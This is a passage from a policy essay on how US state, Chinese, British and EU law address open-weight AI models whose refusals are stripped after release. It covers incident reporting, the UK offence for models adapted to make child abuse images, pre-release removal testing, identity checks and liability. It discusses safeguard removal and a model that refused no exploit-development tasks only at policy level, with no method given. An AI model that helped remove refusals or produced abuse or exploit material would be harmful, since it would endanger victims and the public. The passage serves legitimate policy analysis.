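Three US states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and adds yearly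 independent audits from 2028.

These laws can apply to a company that publishes weights but rarely to a person who alters them. California's law applies to whoever used that much compute to train the model, and the $1,200 job used about 1/46,000 of that amount. The strictest duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes hobbyists and may also exclude a small company with a very capable open model.

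Incident reporting is also less useful once the weights are public, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies. For open weights, the most important parts of the state laws are therefore those that apply before release. They require a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, but not to test the model with the refusals removed. They also may not last in their present form, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

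### China

China regulates generative AI services more than model files. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. When such a company finds illegal content, it must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

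These rules would cover an inference provider that offers an altered model to the Chinese public, so they are stricter on inference providers than European or American law. But they exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, and they set no test for publishing weights. Z.ai therefore has to control what its hosted chatbot tells a user in Beijing, but the rules do not cover a person in another country who downloads GLM-5.3 and removes its refusals.

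### The British ban on purpose

The United Kingdom has outlawed certain models because of the purpose they were made for. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both a file of weights and a website that runs it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

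Child sexual abuse images were already illegal, but models adapted to produce them were not. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) says that offenders train ordinary image models on abuse material or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page that linked to models of 128 named victims. Such a model is itself part of the abuse, and it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for a private person to have one.

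The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but the official text still marked the offence as not in force on August 25. Ministers choose its starting date, and the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that only some of the Act's provisions began on June 29. The Act also created offences for nudification tools, which make fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on these offences in October. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, both sets of offences apply to companies as well as individuals.

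A hosting platform is not liable under the abuse-image offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes it promptly after finding out. A platform can meet this duty, whereas no company could inspect millions of models in advance. The rule also gives platforms less excuse to ignore reports, because a clear report may give them that knowledge.

The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The developer of a general image model doesn't commit the offence merely because someone could misuse the model. The same reasoning probably protects someone who switches off a general model's filter to make legal images of adults, even though the unfiltered model could also produce abuse images. An offence that depends on purpose will therefore miss some dangerous models, and prosecutors may struggle to prove why somebody adapted one, although the training data or the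 advertisement will often provide evidence.

A ban on removing refusals would cover more people, but many of them, such as novelists and security researchers, should not be treated like fraudsters. Unless the law required intent, it could also cover a company whose harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakened refusals. The law would also need to define how much a model must refuse in the first place. Otherwise it would not cover a capable model such as GLM-5.2, which refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks even as released.

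Purpose could be the test for hacking too. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 already makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a program or data intending that somebody use it to commit a computer crime. Nobody seems to have tested this on a language model, but it could reasonably apply to an altered copy that its makers advertise for writing ransomware, and probably not to one advertised for fiction.

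### Requiring a removal test before release

Hadley's proposal that developers try to remove their own guardrails before publishing a model could become a legal duty. EU law may already come close to requiring this. Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, and an evaluation that left the refusals in place would poorly predict what a downloaded model will do. The Commission could state in its next guidance that testing should include attempts to remove the guardrails, without a new law.

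The best objection is that the duty would bind the developers that least need it. A company with customers in Europe would pay for the tests, perhaps delay its model, and lose users to a rival that ignored the rules. Under the guidelines, a developer can also avoid the duty by clearly excluding the EU market, because it is then not the provider there. If a European company then builds the model into a product, that company becomes the provider. People in Europe could still download the model from the internet.

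This is a serious limit, but there are few developers to regulate. The strongest open-weight models come from a handful of companies that want paying customers abroad for their hosted services. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Moonshot published a comparison of its model with and without attack training. Neither appears to have been legally required to do so. If the law required developers to test their models and publish the results, they would have to do only a little more than this. A rule against releasing models that test badly would be much harder to enforce, because the company would have to give up the release itself.

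The law can also hinder testing. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a British government announcement, explains that developers could not check whether their models would make abuse images, because producing one during a test was a crime. The 2026 Act lets ministers authorise organisations to do this testing. Any country that requires removal tests for image models will need a similar exception, because developers would otherwise have to break one law to comply with the other.

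### Requiring inference providers to check their customers

The law could require an inference provider to verify its customers' identities before it runs an altered copy of a very capable model for them. Banks do something similar when they open accounts. The case for this duty is strongest for the largest models, which few criminals can run at home.

Determined attackers would get round this by renting bare servers and installing the model themselves. If lawmakers extended the duty to server companies and made them inspect what customers ran, they would destroy much of the privacy that makes open models worth having. A hospital, for example, might use an open-weight model so that nobody else can read its patients' records.

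A company that rents out servers can check a customer's identity without reading the customer's data. If police later traced an attack to a rented server, they would have a name to start with. Stolen identities would weaken the check, as they do in banking, though they cost money and leave evidence. An attacker could also find a provider in a country that doesn't require this check. That would help a well-organised gang more than someone acting on impulse, so a duty to check identity would probably reduce casual misuse but do little about foreign intelligence services. It would achieve nothing for small models that run on a laptop, so there is no reason to impose it there.

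### Liability for foreseeable modification

Suppose a criminal removes a model's refusals and uses the model to shut down a hospital. The hospital would struggle to recover damages from the criminal, so it might sue the developer. Its lawyers would argue that the developer knew somebody would remove the refusals, since people do this to nearly every popular open model.

American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm, or B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If a month's delay for testing would cost a developer $5 million and lower the chance of a $10 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving is $10 million, so the developer should wait. If the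 delay would lower the chance by only 0.01 points, the expected saving is $1 million and publishing the model at once is reasonable.

A large part of the objection to this kind of liability is that nobody can measure such a probability to within a factor of ten. A developer that can't predict what a court will decide may stop publishing models altogether, including harmless ones, and a university would be more likely to stop than a rich company. The developer would also be paying for a stranger's deliberate crime, which courts are often reluctant to order.

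Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by protecting developers that took specified precautions. A developer would have a defence if it tested the model with its refusals removed, found little uplift and published the result, but not if it found a dangerous ability and released the model anyway. This approach would not require a licence for every release.

Liability has two other weaknesses that a defence wouldn't fix. The victim has to show which model the attacker used, which is hard because private copies leave few traces. A company also can't pay more than it has. In the first example above, a developer worth $2 billion would risk losing only that amount, so the delay would save it an expected $2 million at a cost of $5 million. On financial grounds alone, it would publish without the delay. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, if any insurer were willing to price the risk.

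EU member states have until December 9, 2026, to write a new product liability directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove carelessness. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. A business that sells access to an altered model may therefore become liable for injuries it causes, while a hobbyist who gives one away probably won't. Courts will have to decide whether the original model is defective if its refusals can be removed.

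### Reaching people in other countries

None of these laws can withdraw a file that has already been shared, but some apply to people abroad. The British abuse-image offence will apply to UK nationals and British companies wherever they are, so a British hobbyist can't avoid it by moving to Spain. It will be of little use against a foreigner who never visits Britain and posts under a false name.

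Companies are easier to find than individuals. Three accounts on a single American platform had posted about half the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so a duty on that platform to remove models made for crime would cover copies posted by people of any nationality. The duty would be much less effective if the platform moved abroad or the models spread to private archives. Countries could agree on common rules, and it would be easiest to start with child sexual abuse, because they already widely agree on what is criminal. They disagree much more about hacking tools, which several of their governments use.
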